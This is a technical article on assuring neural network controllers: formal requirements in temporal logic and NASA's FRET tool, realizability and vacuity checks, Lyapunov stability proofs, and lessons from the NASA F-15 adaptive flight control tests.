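# Formal requirements, requirement validation, and stability and convergence proofs in the assurance of neural network controllers

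## Neural network controllers and what must be shown about them

A neural network controller is a neural network that reads the state of a physical system and sets its actuators. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, a review of 83 papers, describe uses in cars, industrial processes, electricity grids and medical devices. Trust in such a controller is hard to justify because its behaviour depends on numerical weights learned in training, which engineers cannot read as they would a hand-written control law. Three kinds of work address this problem: stating in formal logic what the controller must do, checking that those requirements are the right ones, and proving that the controlled system is stable and that any learning converges. A proof covers only a stated property of a stated model, so most of the difficulty lies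 in choosing the property and the model well.

### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Take a pendulum that a motor at the pivot must hold upright. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with the motor's later torques, fixes how it will move: the angle from the vertical and the angular velocity. At regular intervals the controller reads the state and chooses a torque, the torque changes the state, and the controller reads the new state. Plant and controller together, each acting on the other, form the closed loop. If time advances in steps, one line describes it:

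x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the state at step t. The network π maps a state to an actuator command, and the plant model f maps the current state and the command to the next state.

An equilibrium is a state x* in which the closed loop stays once it is there, so that x* = f(x*, π(x*)). For the pendulum, the designer wants this state to be upright and at rest, which requires the network to output exactly zero torque there. Training seldom produces an exact zero, and a small torque at the upright position typically shifts the equilibrium slightly to one side.

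Feedback distinguishes this problem from the analysis of an image classifier, where one wrong output is only one wrong label. In a closed loop, the network's output helps determine its next input, so, as Everett (2021) points out in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, any looseness in an estimate of that output compounds over time.

### Fixed and adapting networks

A fixed network's weights do not change after training, while an adapting network keeps changing its weights as it controls the plant. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, call these pre-trained and online learning networks. They consider pre-trained networks easier to check because an engineer can compute in advance what the network should output, to within an acceptable error.

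The equation shows why. With a fixed network, π is one function and the analyst can study it before anyone switches the system on. With an adapting network the weights w become part of what evolves:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t), w(t))),  w(t+1) = g(w(t), x(t))

where g is the learning rule, written here in its simplest form. A stability claim now has to cover the pair (x, w), and a check of the weights as they stood on the day of delivery says little about the weights an hour into a flight. Zhang and Li draw the practical conclusion that fixed networks allow verification in advance, while adapting ones call for verification at run time as well.

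One solution is to forbid learning in service. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, give this as an example of a constraint that keeps a safety argument valid, since no later change to the network can undermine it. They also warn that such constraints may reduce performance too much. A controller meant to cope with a damaged aircraft would clearly be limited by this constraint, because nobody can train it beforehand on every way an aircraft can break.

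### Why testing does not settle the matter

Suppose the claim is that the pendulum returns to the upright position from every state in some region. One test run that starts in the region and ends with the pendulum hanging down refutes the claim, but no number of successful runs can establish it, for two reasons.

The region contains far more states than anyone can test. With five inputs, ten values of each make 100,000 combinations, and a hundred values of each make ten billion. Even the finer grid leaves gaps, where a network can behave differently than at the surrounding points. A test run also stops after some number of steps, whereas "returns to the equilibrium and stays near it" is a claim about all later steps. A test can therefore miss a slow drift or a slowly growing oscillation.

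Mathematical analysis can cover the states between test points. If the analyst can prove that the network's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input (L is then a Lipschitz constant of the network), each test also bounds the output at nearby states. If L = 10 and every state in the region is within 0.05 of a tested state, every output in the region is within 0.5 of a tested output. Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, used Lipschitz constants to bound the output and error, for all possible inputs, of networks that replace lookup tables in flight control. These bounds cover only the network. To prove a claim about the closed loop, the analyst still has to combine such a bound with f and work out the effects over time.

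Testing still has a large role because it finds faults with little effort and is the only method that involves the real plant. Kurd and Kelly conclude that a safety case for a highly critical network needs arguments from both analysis and testing.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system, or a model of it, meets its written requirements. Requirement validation checks that those requirements describe what is needed and that a controller could meet them. Engineers also use "validation" for trials of the finished product against its intended use.

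Mackall and colleagues follow the second usage. They repeat the familiar slogans that verification is building the product right and validation is building the right product, and they count tests from workstation simulation to piloted flight as validation. They call checks on the requirements "requirements verification". Larson, Burken and colleagues, who worked on the same aircraft, write in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* of validating hardware "to the requirements", which is close to what others would call verification. Readers of this literature therefore have to check what was compared with what, rather than rely on the term used.

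### The 2002 NASA report

Mackall and colleagues' report for two NASA centres, Dryden and Ames, is an early example of listing requirements checks and stability proofs together. It was prompted by the Intelligent Flight Control System, a research project on a heavily modified F-15 fighter that aimed to develop a control system able to keep flying a damaged aircraft. By the report's count, at least ten aircraft had suffered major flight control failures over the previous thirty years, with more than 1,100 deaths.

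The design had both kinds of network. A fixed network supplied the aircraft's expected stability and control derivatives, the coefficients that describe how forces and moments respond to variables such as angle of attack and rudder deflection. A separate algorithm estimated the same coefficients from sensor data in flight. When the two sets of values differed, an adapting network calculated a correction and passed it to a conventional controller, which recalculated its feedback gains ten times a second. Neither network moved the control surfaces directly. In the notation above, π stands for that whole chain, and a result about either network alone does not establish how the aircraft flies.

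Under the report's checks, requirements must be feasible, consistent and testable, and the safety-related ones must be correct "as shown by suitably rigorous methods". Further checks, specific to neural networks, must confirm the description of the learning algorithm, the criterion for stopping training, the range of acceptable outputs and the size of acceptable errors. The training set needs enough data for the number of weights and must include every variable that matters; for landing, these include flap setting and landing gear position as well as speed, altitude and angle of attack. The report adds that a low average error does not show that the network has learned the whole flight envelope, so gaps may remain.

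The last group of checks includes the "appropriateness and use of stability proofs for the adapting algorithm". The planned proof used a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system comes to rest, and the report lists five properties for the reviewer to confirm:

- the function is continuous, with continuous first partial derivatives, over the domain;
- it is strictly positive except at the equilibrium;
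- it is zero at the equilibrium;
- it approaches infinity at infinity;
- its first difference, the change from one step to the next, is strictly negative in the domain except at the equilibrium.

This is a usable checklist, but it does not specify what must converge. The wording ties the proof to the adapting algorithm, and the report's glossary defines a Lyapunov function as an objective that every learning step decreases until it reaches a local minimum. On that reading, the proof shows that learning converges, but showing that the aircraft settles requires a different theorem, about a function of the aircraft's state (or of state and weights together), even though the five conditions are written the same way.

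The stability proof is on the list for adapting networks, which the report covers least. The report concentrates on fixed networks and covers only one adapting type, the Dynamic Cell Structure used in the early F-15 design. It says it does not cover the others comprehensively and refers to research then under way at NASA.

### How the flight programme ended

*NASA #837 Tribute* (Rhoades, 2009) dates the first build of the system on the aircraft to 24 July 2002, six weeks after the report. The second generation, from 13 January 2006, used a different design, described in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* by Burken, Hanson and colleagues. Its adapting networks added corrections directly to the control commands, and a Lyapunov proof guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded.

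The engineers tested it by injecting failures in flight. Adaptation generally improved pitch control significantly when they altered the action of the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing, to make the aircraft less stable. When they jammed one stabilator, half of the moving tail that provides most of the pitch and roll control, the results were mixed and the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response get out of phase and amplify each other. Pilots rated precise formation flying with the jammed surface on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The average rating was 4 without adaptation and 5 with it, and one pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would take more data.

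They diagnosed a feedback loop between the tracking error and one of the network's weights. One input to the network was the output of an ordinary error-correcting controller, and the network's learning signal came from the same error, so the two nearly always had the same sign and the corresponding weight tended to grow in one direction. Messages between the network's processor and the flight computer took four or five frames of 0.0125 seconds, or some 50 to 60 milliseconds. This delay produced tracking errors whenever the pilot moved the stick, and the errors made the weight grow. The larger weight acted as a higher gain, which caused oscillations and therefore more error. This behavior is consistent with a guarantee of boundedness, since a bounded oscillation can still make an aircraft miserable to fly.

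A revised version, Gen2a, removed the input that had caused trouble, slowed learning during large manoeuvres and made weights decay. It first flew on 2 September 2008. In a banking manoeuvre with the stabilator jammed, the largest roll-rate error was 7 degrees per second with adaptation, down from about 14 without it, and the average rating for formation flying improved to 3. The aircraft made its last flight on 30 January 2009. Burken and colleagues presented the results at a conference in Seattle that April. Their slides included a list of questions, one of which was "How can we certify a Neural Network?", and they noted that the talk did not answer all of them.

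### Four links

An argument for using a neural network to control a physical plant has four steps. The F-15 work shows how each step can fail, or at least weaken.

1. The requirements are right. The F-15's flight computers had to disconnect the network and revert to conventional control when the aircraft exceeded set limits. Larson and colleagues simulated a network fault that threw the controls hard over in pitch. The monitor tripped at 6 g, as designed, and momentum carried the aircraft on to about 10.5 g. In the equivalent roll test the lateral acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not trip at all. It did what its designers had asked for, and they had asked for the wrong thing. A new limiter held the pitch excursion to about 2.3 g.

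2. The modelled closed loop meets the requirements. This is where proof does its work, and the theorem has to end in the property that the requirement names. "The error stays bounded" does not imply "the error falls below 2 degrees per second within one second", and neither implies that a pilot will find the aircraft easy to fly.

3. The model covers the plant. The function f is an engineer's description of the aircraft. Bosworth, in NASA slides on the F-15 tests, reports that the real aircraft was more stable than the aerodynamic model predicted, so that the simulated damage destabilised it less than intended. That error happened to fall on the safe side. An equal error in the other direction could leave a correct proof about f with nothing to say about the aircraft, unless the proof allowed for a range of models wide enough to include the true one.

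4. The running software matches the modelled controller. The F-15 team drew the controller as a block diagram, generated C code from it and compiled that code for the flight processor, running the same check-case at each stage. Larson and colleagues note that the final stage never matches exactly, because the aircraft's data bus carries 16-bit values where the model has 64-bit ones. The team therefore accepted agreement within a tolerance. A stability proof carries over to the flying system only if its margins can absorb that discrepancy, along with the delays that the block diagram leaves out.

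## Writing the requirements in a formal language

A formal requirement is written in a logic that gives it one exact meaning, so that software can analyse it. Engineers nearly always start from ordinary sentences, some of which are much closer to logic than others. An appendix to the report by Mackall and colleagues has useful examples in its sample requirements for the F-15's fixed network, which output 44 stability and control derivatives.

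### The F-15 sample requirements

| Sample requirement for the network | Can an engineer check it as written? |
|---|---|
| Use less than 512 KB of program memory and 256 KB of working memory | Yes |
| Run at approximately 40 Hz on the flight processor | Yes, once someone sets a tolerance for "approximately" |
| Cover altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6 | Yes |
| Keep the maximum error below about 15% of the variable's range | At test points, yes; between them, only with a bound on the network's output |
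| Keep the root-mean-square error below about 5% of the range | Yes, for a stated set of test points |
| Be "accurate enough to ensure vehicle stability" | No |

The appendix gives the 5% limit in two versions, once for the root-mean-square error and once for "the average error". The root mean square gives large errors more weight, so a network can meet one limit and exceed the other. For example, a network that is off by 3% at nine out of every ten test points and by 14% at the tenth has an average error of 4.1%, which is within the limit, but a root-mean-square error of 5.3%, which is above it.

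The altitude range is exact, but it restricts only the network's input, not the aircraft's altitude. Software ahead of the network replaces any altitude below 5,000 feet with 5,000 and limits the other inputs in the same way, so the network never receives a value outside its range. The aircraft can still descend to 2,000 feet, where the network would supply derivatives for 5,000 feet. To exclude that case, the engineers would need a requirement on the aircraft or its flight computers, for example that the computers disconnect the network below 5,000 feet.

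### What would connect the error limits to stability

Stability is a property of the closed loop, while the error limits apply to the network alone. Connecting them would require a proof that a controller using the estimated derivatives keeps the real aircraft stable at every flight condition in the envelope, whenever each estimate differs from the true value by at most 15% of that derivative's range. The proof could not rely on the root-mean-square limit, because that limit allows a large error at a single flight condition, where the aircraft could lose stability.

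The statement is far from obvious, because a network could meet its accuracy requirement and still give the controller a derivative with the wrong sign. The requirement allows an error of 15% of the derivative's range, which can be larger than the derivative itself. For example, if a derivative runs from −1.0 to 0.2 across the envelope, its range is 1.2 and the allowed error is 0.18. Where the true value is −0.1, the network may return 0.08. If this derivative relates pitching moment to angle of attack, a negative value means that the nose tends to swing back after a disturbance, and a positive value means that it tends to swing further away.

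The closest thing to this link in the appendix is a test in which engineers were to raise each of three primary derivatives by 100% and lower it by 50%, then confirm that the aircraft still flew acceptably and that its gain and phase margins stayed within limits. These margins measure how much extra amplification or delay a loop can take before it becomes unstable. The test is severe, but it never changes a derivative's sign and leaves the other 41 derivatives unchanged.

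### Temporal logic

Requirements on the closed loop concern behaviour over time, so they need a logic that can express time. Linear temporal logic makes statements about one run of a system, a sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on. A simple statement such as |θ| ≤ 0.5, where θ is the pendulum's angle from the vertical in radians, is true or false at each step. Temporal operators build on such statements:

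- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

Metric temporal logic adds time limits to these operators. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) defines the bounded "until" as requiring q to become true within n steps and p to hold at every step before q does. The other bounded operators follow from this one. "Eventually within n steps", F≤n q, is the bounded "until" with p always true, and G≤n p means that p does not fail within n steps.

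Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to real-valued signals in continuous time. It also gives each formula a number, the satisfaction margin, which is positive if the run satisfied the formula and negative if it did not. For |θ| ≤ 0.5, the margin at any moment is 0.5 − |θ|. "Always" takes the smallest margin over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. When "and" joins two statements, the combined margin is the smaller of the two.

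If a pendulum's angle peaks at 0.42 radians, then "always |θ| ≤ 0.5" has a margin of 0.08, so a measurement error of up to 0.08 radians at every moment would not have changed whether the requirement was met. A program can look for failures by searching for starting states that make the margin smaller, but the margin is known only for the runs that someone has tried. When a formula mixes quantities, such as an angle and a torque, the engineer has to scale them before computing the margin, since 0.08 radians and 0.08 newton-metres are not comparable.

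### A safety limit, a deadline and stability

Suppose that the pendulum must never lean too far, that it must settle in time, and that the upright position must be asymptotically stable. No motor of limited strength can recover the pendulum from every position and speed, so the first two requirements apply only to runs that start in some set S of states.

The safety limit is the simplest:

x(0) ∈ S → G (|θ| ≤ 0.5)

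For a deadline of three seconds, it is tempting to write F≤3s (|θ| ≤ 0.05). A pendulum that swings straight through the upright position at full speed satisfies this formula, because its angle is small for an instant. The requirement needs a second operator:

x(0) ∈ S → F≤3s G (|θ| ≤ 0.05)

Now the angle must become small within three seconds and stay small forever. For a test, an engineer would replace G with something like G≤10s and accept a weaker claim.

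Asymptotic stability has two parts. States that start near the equilibrium x* must stay near it: for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that

|x(0) − x*| < δ → G (|x − x*| < ε)

They must also tend to it: there is a distance r > 0 such that, for every ε > 0,

|x(0) − x*| < r → F G (|x − x*| < ε)

The temporal operators express the parts about time, but the logic cannot express "for every ε" and "there is a δ" because its formulas use fixed numbers. An engineer can pick one number and write F G (|x − x*| < 0.01), but this requirement is weaker, because a permanent oscillation of size 0.009 satisfies it. Stability does not imply the other two requirements either, because it sets no deadline and a stable pendulum can lean to 0.8 radians on its way back to upright.

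### FRET and its structured English

Few engineers would write these formulas by hand and get them all right. NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), an open-source program that accepts requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH and translates them into temporal logic. A slide presentation by Mavridou, *Let's speak FRETish*, has this example: "In cruising mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude". A FRETISH requirement has five fields around the word "shall":

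- Scope says in which modes of operation the requirement applies, here "in cruising mode". Other options include "before", "after" and "only in". Without a scope, the requirement covers the whole run.
- Condition says what triggers the requirement. The example has none.
- Component names the part of the system that must comply, here the autopilot.
- Timing says when the response must hold, here "always". There are ten options, including "immediately", "within" some time, "for" some time and "until" a stop condition.
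- Response is the statement that must be true.

FRET's translation works field by field. "Always" requires the response to hold throughout whatever interval the scope picks out. "In cruising mode" picks out each interval from the first step in that mode up to, but not including, the first step after it. FRET combines the two into a formula stating that, whenever the mode ends, the response has held at every step since the mode began. It then simplifies this to

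H (cruising → (altitude_hold → maintain_altitude))

where H ("historically") means at every step so far. A formula about the past suits a monitor that runs during flight, since the monitor has no access to the future. FRET also produces a version about the future, with G in place of H.

The fields require engineers to settle questions that ordinary English leaves open. Mavridou's slides show requirements from a set of challenge problems published by Lockheed Martin, including what an autopilot shall do "when the sensor data is not good". This wording leaves unclear whether the requirement applies at every moment when the data are bad or only at the moment when they become bad, and whether the autopilot must react at once or within some time. In current FRETISH, "upon" marks the moment a condition becomes true, and "whenever" covers every moment at which it holds.

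A requirement can still go wrong if the writer leaves out the timing, because FRET then assumes "eventually". The safety limit above is "The pendulum shall always satisfy |θ| ≤ 0.5". Without "always" it becomes F (|θ| ≤ 0.5), which a pendulum satisfies if it is within the limit once. FRET also has no timing option for "from some moment on, for ever". The settling deadline can be written with a clock variable t, as "whenever t ≥ 3 the pendulum shall immediately satisfy |θ| ≤ 0.05", but convergence without a deadline has no such workaround.

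The translation can contain errors. Mavridou and colleagues proved in 2025 that an extended version of FRET always produces well-formed formulas. The proof covers only grammar, so they checked meaning by generating small random models and comparing each formula's result with that of a separate program, for all 560 combinations of field options. The comparison exposed a mistake in how they had handled scopes. If a mode of operation never ended, the formula imposed no constraint. Experienced logicians had written the incorrect formula, which looked much like the correct one.

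### The aircraft engine controller

*FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes how FRET worked in an industrial project. United Technologies Research Center in Ireland supplied the design of a controller for an airliner's turbofan engine, 14 requirements in English and 20 outline test cases. The controller is conventional software, designed as a block diagram and related to published designs. The study therefore shows what formalisation does for a control requirement but does not address learned components.

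The researchers began by translating each English requirement into one FRETISH requirement. They then met the company's engineers for an hour each month over ten months and wrote 28 more detailed "child" requirements, which made 42 in all. One of the original sentences reads: "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied". The discussions changed it in several ways:

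- "Control objectives" came with three examples: settling time, overshoot and steady-state error. These turned out to be the only objectives, so the researchers wrote one child requirement for each.
- "Sensor faults" became a reading too far from its nominal value, or no reading at all.
- "While tracking pilot commands", a phrase that recurs throughout the document, turned out to have a precise meaning in terms of the old and new thrust settings.
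- The engineers had omitted a start and an end. The objectives apply from when the gap between the reference and observed values exceeds one threshold until it falls below another.

The researchers report that they misunderstood some of the text at first. The company's engineers found the FRETISH versions much clearer than the English, but they already knew other formal tools, so other firms might find the switch to FRETISH harder.

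The published requirements also show that formalisation can still go wrong. All 14 first-stage requirements omit the timing, so FRET translates them with "eventually". Six of them concern operating limits such as the maximum shaft speed and, taken literally, allow an engine to overspeed for ten minutes as long as it slows down afterwards. The child requirements replace "eventually" with "until" clauses.

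The faulty sensor is also described inconsistently. In one test case its reading deviates by at most R per cent from the nominal value, whereas the formal condition is true for any deviation greater than R. Farrell and colleagues themselves point out that the observed thrust should have its old value in the condition and its new value in the response. The notation does not mark this change, so a literal reading can require both values at the same moment. Checking realizability, meaning whether any controller could meet the requirements, is one way to find such conflicts.

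### Requirements at three levels

The engine requirements all apply to the controller, but a neural network controller needs requirements at several levels. System requirements concern the whole product in its surroundings, for example that an aircraft must not leave the runway. Closed-loop requirements, such as the three pendulum formulas, concern the state of the plant over time. Network requirements, such as the error limits for the F-15, concern only the network's inputs and outputs.

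The plant model links the last two. Suppose that, near the upright position, the intended controller pushes the pendulum back with a net 0.5 newton-metres per radian of tilt, after subtracting the pull of gravity. If the network's torque is off by a constant amount d, the pendulum comes to rest where 0.5|θ| = |d|, at an angle of 2|d|. Keeping it within 0.05 radians requires a network error of at most 0.025 newton-metres near the upright position. If an engineer instead borrowed a limit of "5% of range" for a motor that can produce between −1 and +1 newton-metre, the allowed error would be 0.1 newton-metres, and the pendulum could rest 0.2 radians from the vertical, four times the allowed angle. A varying error would also require an analysis of the motion.

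A requirement can also get lost between levels when an average replaces a worst case, as with the 5% limit on the F-15 network. A network controlling a pendulum may then be accurate almost everywhere except near the equilibrium, where the pendulum spends most of its time. A requirement can also get lost when no team is responsible for an assumption. If a network's error limit holds only above 5,000 feet, some other component has to deal with lower altitudes, and a team that reads only its own requirements will not know this.

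Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, that analysing a learned model in isolation is not enough for a safety-critical use. Their example is a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and the flight management system and autopilot steer. The report sets requirements at system, high and low level, and adds a separate requirement on the flight management system, which has to act on the networks' estimates. Pai (2025) addresses the same problem in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Engineers usually judge a learned model by the metrics in its own performance requirements, whereas a safety assessment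 starts from the whole system and works down.

FRET lets a user record that one requirement is the child of another, but it does not check that the children together guarantee the parent. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025), a review of four projects, describes these links as a way to group and trace requirements. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), on a robot that helps people dress, still calls them purely organisational. In the engine study, Farrell and colleagues suggested treating the link as formal refinement, which would require a proof that the detailed version permits nothing that the abstract one forbids. They gave some of the definitions needed for such a proof but left the proof for later.

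### What resists formalisation

For the pendulum, the network's inputs are an angle and a velocity, and a formula can refer to both. A camera image is harder. Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann (2023), in *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns*, collected requirements for learned components from academic and industrial sources. A follow-up by Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024), *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, includes several for taxiing. Two concern TaxiNet, which uses a neural network to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline from camera images, and three come from a similar NASA project:

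1. The aircraft stays within a specified distance of the centreline while taxiing.
2. The aircraft does not veer off the sides of the runway.
3. The network outputs an angle between −90 and 90 degrees.
4. The network achieves at least X% accuracy on training data and Y% on test data.
5. The network is robust to small changes in the image's pixels.

The two aircraft requirements are easy to formalise because they concern position. Both can be written as G (|offset| ≤ d), with one value of d for the centreline limit and another for the runway's edge. The angle requirement is also exact but weak, since a network that always outputs zero meets it.

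The designer wants the network to satisfy something like "for every image of the runway taken from an offset y, the estimate is within e of y". This is hard to formalize because no one has a formula in terms of pixel values that covers every such image, including those taken in rain, at dusk, or with worn paint or another aircraft's shadow across the line. The accuracy and robustness requirements are substitutes. The accuracy requirement replaces "every image" with a data set, so its value depends on how well the data represent real runways. The robustness requirement has an exact form for a given image z: if no pixel of another image z′ differs from z by more than ε, then the network's outputs for z and z′ differ by at most δ. Software can check this, but the requirement covers only images that closely resemble z, and it does not imply that the output for z is correct.

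Uncertainty about images is one reason many requirements for learned components contain probabilities. For TaxiNet, the centreline limit must hold 95% of the time and the runway limit 100% of the time, and the engineers record these figures separately from the requirement sentences. "95% of the time" has at least two meanings. It could mean that the aircraft is within the limit for 95% of each journey, which would allow it to spend 30 seconds of a ten-minute taxi outside the limit. It could also mean that in 95% of journeys the aircraft never exceeds the limit.

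In 2025 Mavridou and colleagues added a probability field to FRETISH, just before the timing field, and translated the extended language into a probabilistic temporal logic. The second meaning, that with probability at least 0.95 the offset always stays within d, is written in that logic as P≥0.95 [G (|offset| ≤ d)].

The position of the probability field in a FRETISH requirement means that the probability applies only to the response. A detector that must report other vehicles on the runway therefore has to do so with the stated probability each time such an intruder appears. If the probability applied to the whole sentence "whenever there is an intruder, the detector reports it", and intruders appeared in one take-off in a thousand, a detector that never worked would satisfy the requirement with probability 0.999.

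The researchers tried the extended language on 391 requirements and could express 334, or about 85%. Most of the failures involved time intervals that do not start at zero, a bounded "until", or nested temporal operators. The 334 included all 21 requirements for an industrial system that combines learned and traditional sensors for taxiing, take-off and landing. Confirming that these 21 had the intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion with the company. In one of them, the required detection probability is "greater than 0.99%" in the published English but 0.9999 in the formal version.

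Language models can now draft requirements quickly, and Mavridou and colleagues discuss structured English as an intermediate step between such drafts and formal logic. Their evaluation covers what FRETISH can express, not how often a language model chooses the right scope, condition or timing. A wrong choice still produces a well-formed formula, so a syntax check will not find it. The intermediate step gives an engineer a sentence to check. A missing "always" is fairly easy to notice in FRETISH but much harder to notice in the generated formula, which can run to several lines of nested brackets for a single take-off requirement.

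## Checking that the requirements are the right ones

A requirement can be well formed and exact and still be the wrong one. Engineers use five checks, which find different kinds of mistake:

| Check | Condition to confirm | Pendulum example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | At least one behaviour satisfies all the requirements | "The angle always stays within 0.5 radians" and "the angle eventually exceeds 1 radian" |
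| Realizability | Some controller can satisfy them all, whatever the permitted environment does | "The angle always stays within 0.5 radians", when someone may push the pendulum as hard as they like |
| Vacuity | No requirement holds merely because its trigger never occurs | "When the motor overheats, the torque shall be zero", checked on a model with a constant motor temperature |
| Completeness | The requirements cover every situation that can arise | No requirement covers the loss of the angle reading |
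| Agreement with needs | The requirements match what the users and the hazard analysis need | A fast-moving pendulum could injure someone, but the requirements limit only the angle |

Software can often determine whether requirements are consistent, realizable and non-vacuous, and it can find some gaps in them. People have to judge whether the requirements match the actual needs, because software can compare a formula only with other formulas or with a model.

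Vacuity is easy to overlook because the verification tool reports success. In the F-15's simulated roll test, for example, a requirement to disconnect the network above the lateral acceleration limit held vacuously because the aircraft never reached that limit.

### Why consistency is not enough

Suppose that a controller has one output, y, and two rules:

- when p, the output shall exceed 1: G (p → y > 1)
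- when q, the output shall be below 0: G (q → y < 0)

These rules are consistent, because an output of 2 satisfies both if only p ever holds. But if the environment can make p and q true at the same step, the output would have to be both above 1 and below 0, so no controller can meet both rules.

Consistency requires only that some inputs and some outputs fit together. Realizability requires an implementation that complies regardless of what the environment does, as Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, define it. If i(t) is the environment's input at step t, the condition is that

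for every i(0) there is a y(0) such that for every i(1) there is a y(1) such that … all the requirements hold.

The order of the choices matters because a controller has no access to future inputs. For example, a rule might require an alarm to sound one second before every gust of wind. For any sequence of gusts, some sequence of alarms satisfies the rule, but a controller without a forecast cannot produce it.

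Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, describe a graduate class in which they relied on consistency. Six teams of students specified the software of a simple microwave oven, formalised requirements for its components and used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven. All six completed their proofs, but only one team had written component requirements that anyone could implement. Another team required the remaining cooking time to fall while the oven was cooking, and to stay the same whenever the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a button. These two rules contradict each other when the oven is cooking with its keypad enabled and nobody presses a button. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof was valid even though no oven could meet the team's requirements in that situation.

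### Realizability as a game

A realizability check treats the requirements as the rules of a game. In each round, the environment chooses an input that the assumptions permit, and the controller then chooses an output. The controller loses if it ever has no output that satisfies the requirements. The requirements are realizable if the controller has a strategy that never loses.

A controller may be able to meet its requirements at the next step but later reach a state where it can't. Gacek and colleagues give the example of a counter that must fall by one at every step and never go below zero. A counter at 5 can take the next step, but after five steps it reaches zero and has no legal move. They call a state viable if, for every permitted input, the controller has a response that meets the requirements and leads to another viable state.

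If there are finitely many states, a program can find the viable ones by elimination. It starts with all states and deletes each one in which some input leaves the controller without a legal move to a remaining state. Each deletion can leave other states without such a move, so the program repeats this step until there is nothing left to delete. If a permitted starting state remains, the requirements are realizable, and any controller that always moves legally to a remaining state will meet them.

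When requirements involve quantities with infinitely many values, such as angles and speeds, realizability is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every case. Gacek and colleagues used approximations and a solver for formulas about numbers. Their tool found 11 of 20 component models realizable and 7 unrealizable, and it ran out of time on the other two. Their fast algorithm can wrongly reject realizable requirements, so they confirmed all seven rejections by hand. FRET makes checking easier by splitting the requirements into groups that it can check separately. In one example from Mavridou's *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, 12 requirements split into six groups.

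For a neural network controller, a positive result means only that a suitable controller exists, not that the trained network is one or that training could find one.

When the controller loses, the engineer needs to know which requirements cause the loss. The tools for Spectra, a specification language for systems that react to their surroundings, look for a small subset of the requirements that is unrealizable on its own, which *Spectra* (2019) describes as locally minimal. The basic method is to remove requirements and repeat the check, keeping a removal only if the remaining requirements are still unrealizable. The tools can also produce a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force any controller to break a requirement. For the two rules above, the environment would set p and q together.

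A set of requirements can contain several conflicts. If a third rule says "when r, the output shall exceed 2", the rule about q conflicts with each of the others, and repairing only one of these conflicts leaves the set unrealizable. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives an example with the same structure. It describes repairing a conflict by weakening a requirement or by adding an assumption that rules out the environment behaviour causing it.

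### What an assumption repairs or hides

An engineer could make the two rules realizable by assuming that p and q never hold together. Suppose p means "the left limit switch is pressed", q means "the right limit switch is pressed", and the pendulum cannot touch both switches at once. The assumption then seems reasonable, but it fails if a switch sticks. The check will not detect this failure, because the game excludes every run that breaks an assumption.

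Gacek and colleagues found a case like this in a flight control system with four redundant computers, designed for a NASA aircraft simulation. One component set the gain on signals to the actuators. The gain had to be 1 if the data link between computers had failed, and 0 if the link had declared the component faulty. A failed link that declared the component faulty would therefore require the gain to be both 1 and 0. Neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those who formalised them had noticed the conflict, which the tool found in about a second.

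The researchers restored realizability by assuming that a failed link does not report the component as faulty. But a broken data link might well send a false report. Someone would have to show from the link's design that it cannot, or decide which gain should take priority.

### The ten Lockheed Martin problems

Lockheed Martin published ten challenge problems, inspired by flight control and vehicle management systems, to test formal methods. Each has requirements in English and a model in Simulink, the block-diagram software that many control engineers use. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, translated the requirements with FRET and checked the models against them. Of 74 requirements, they formalised 69 and analysed 64 with Kind 2, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples:

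| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Proved for the model | 23 |
| Counterexample found | 23 |
| Undecided | 18 |

Each of the 23 counterexamples could result from a fault in the requirement, the model or the analysis. The solver could not handle some functions, so the researchers replaced them with looser descriptions, for example treating a cosine as any number between −1 and 1. One counterexample depended on the cosine of zero being zero, when it is actually 1.

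The analysis did find real faults in the requirements. In one problem, an autopilot had to move from its "transition" state to "standby" when the pilot was in control, and from "transition" to "nominal" when the system was supported and the sensor data were good. These conditions can all hold at once, in which case the requirements conflict. The researchers had not yet added a realizability check, so they found the conflict through the model, which met the first requirement and broke the second. Adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the second requirement removed the conflict.

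They also found a vacuous case in another autopilot, where one of the modes that triggered a requirement was unreachable. Two of the five requirements they did not formalise were so unclear that even their control engineer could not interpret them.

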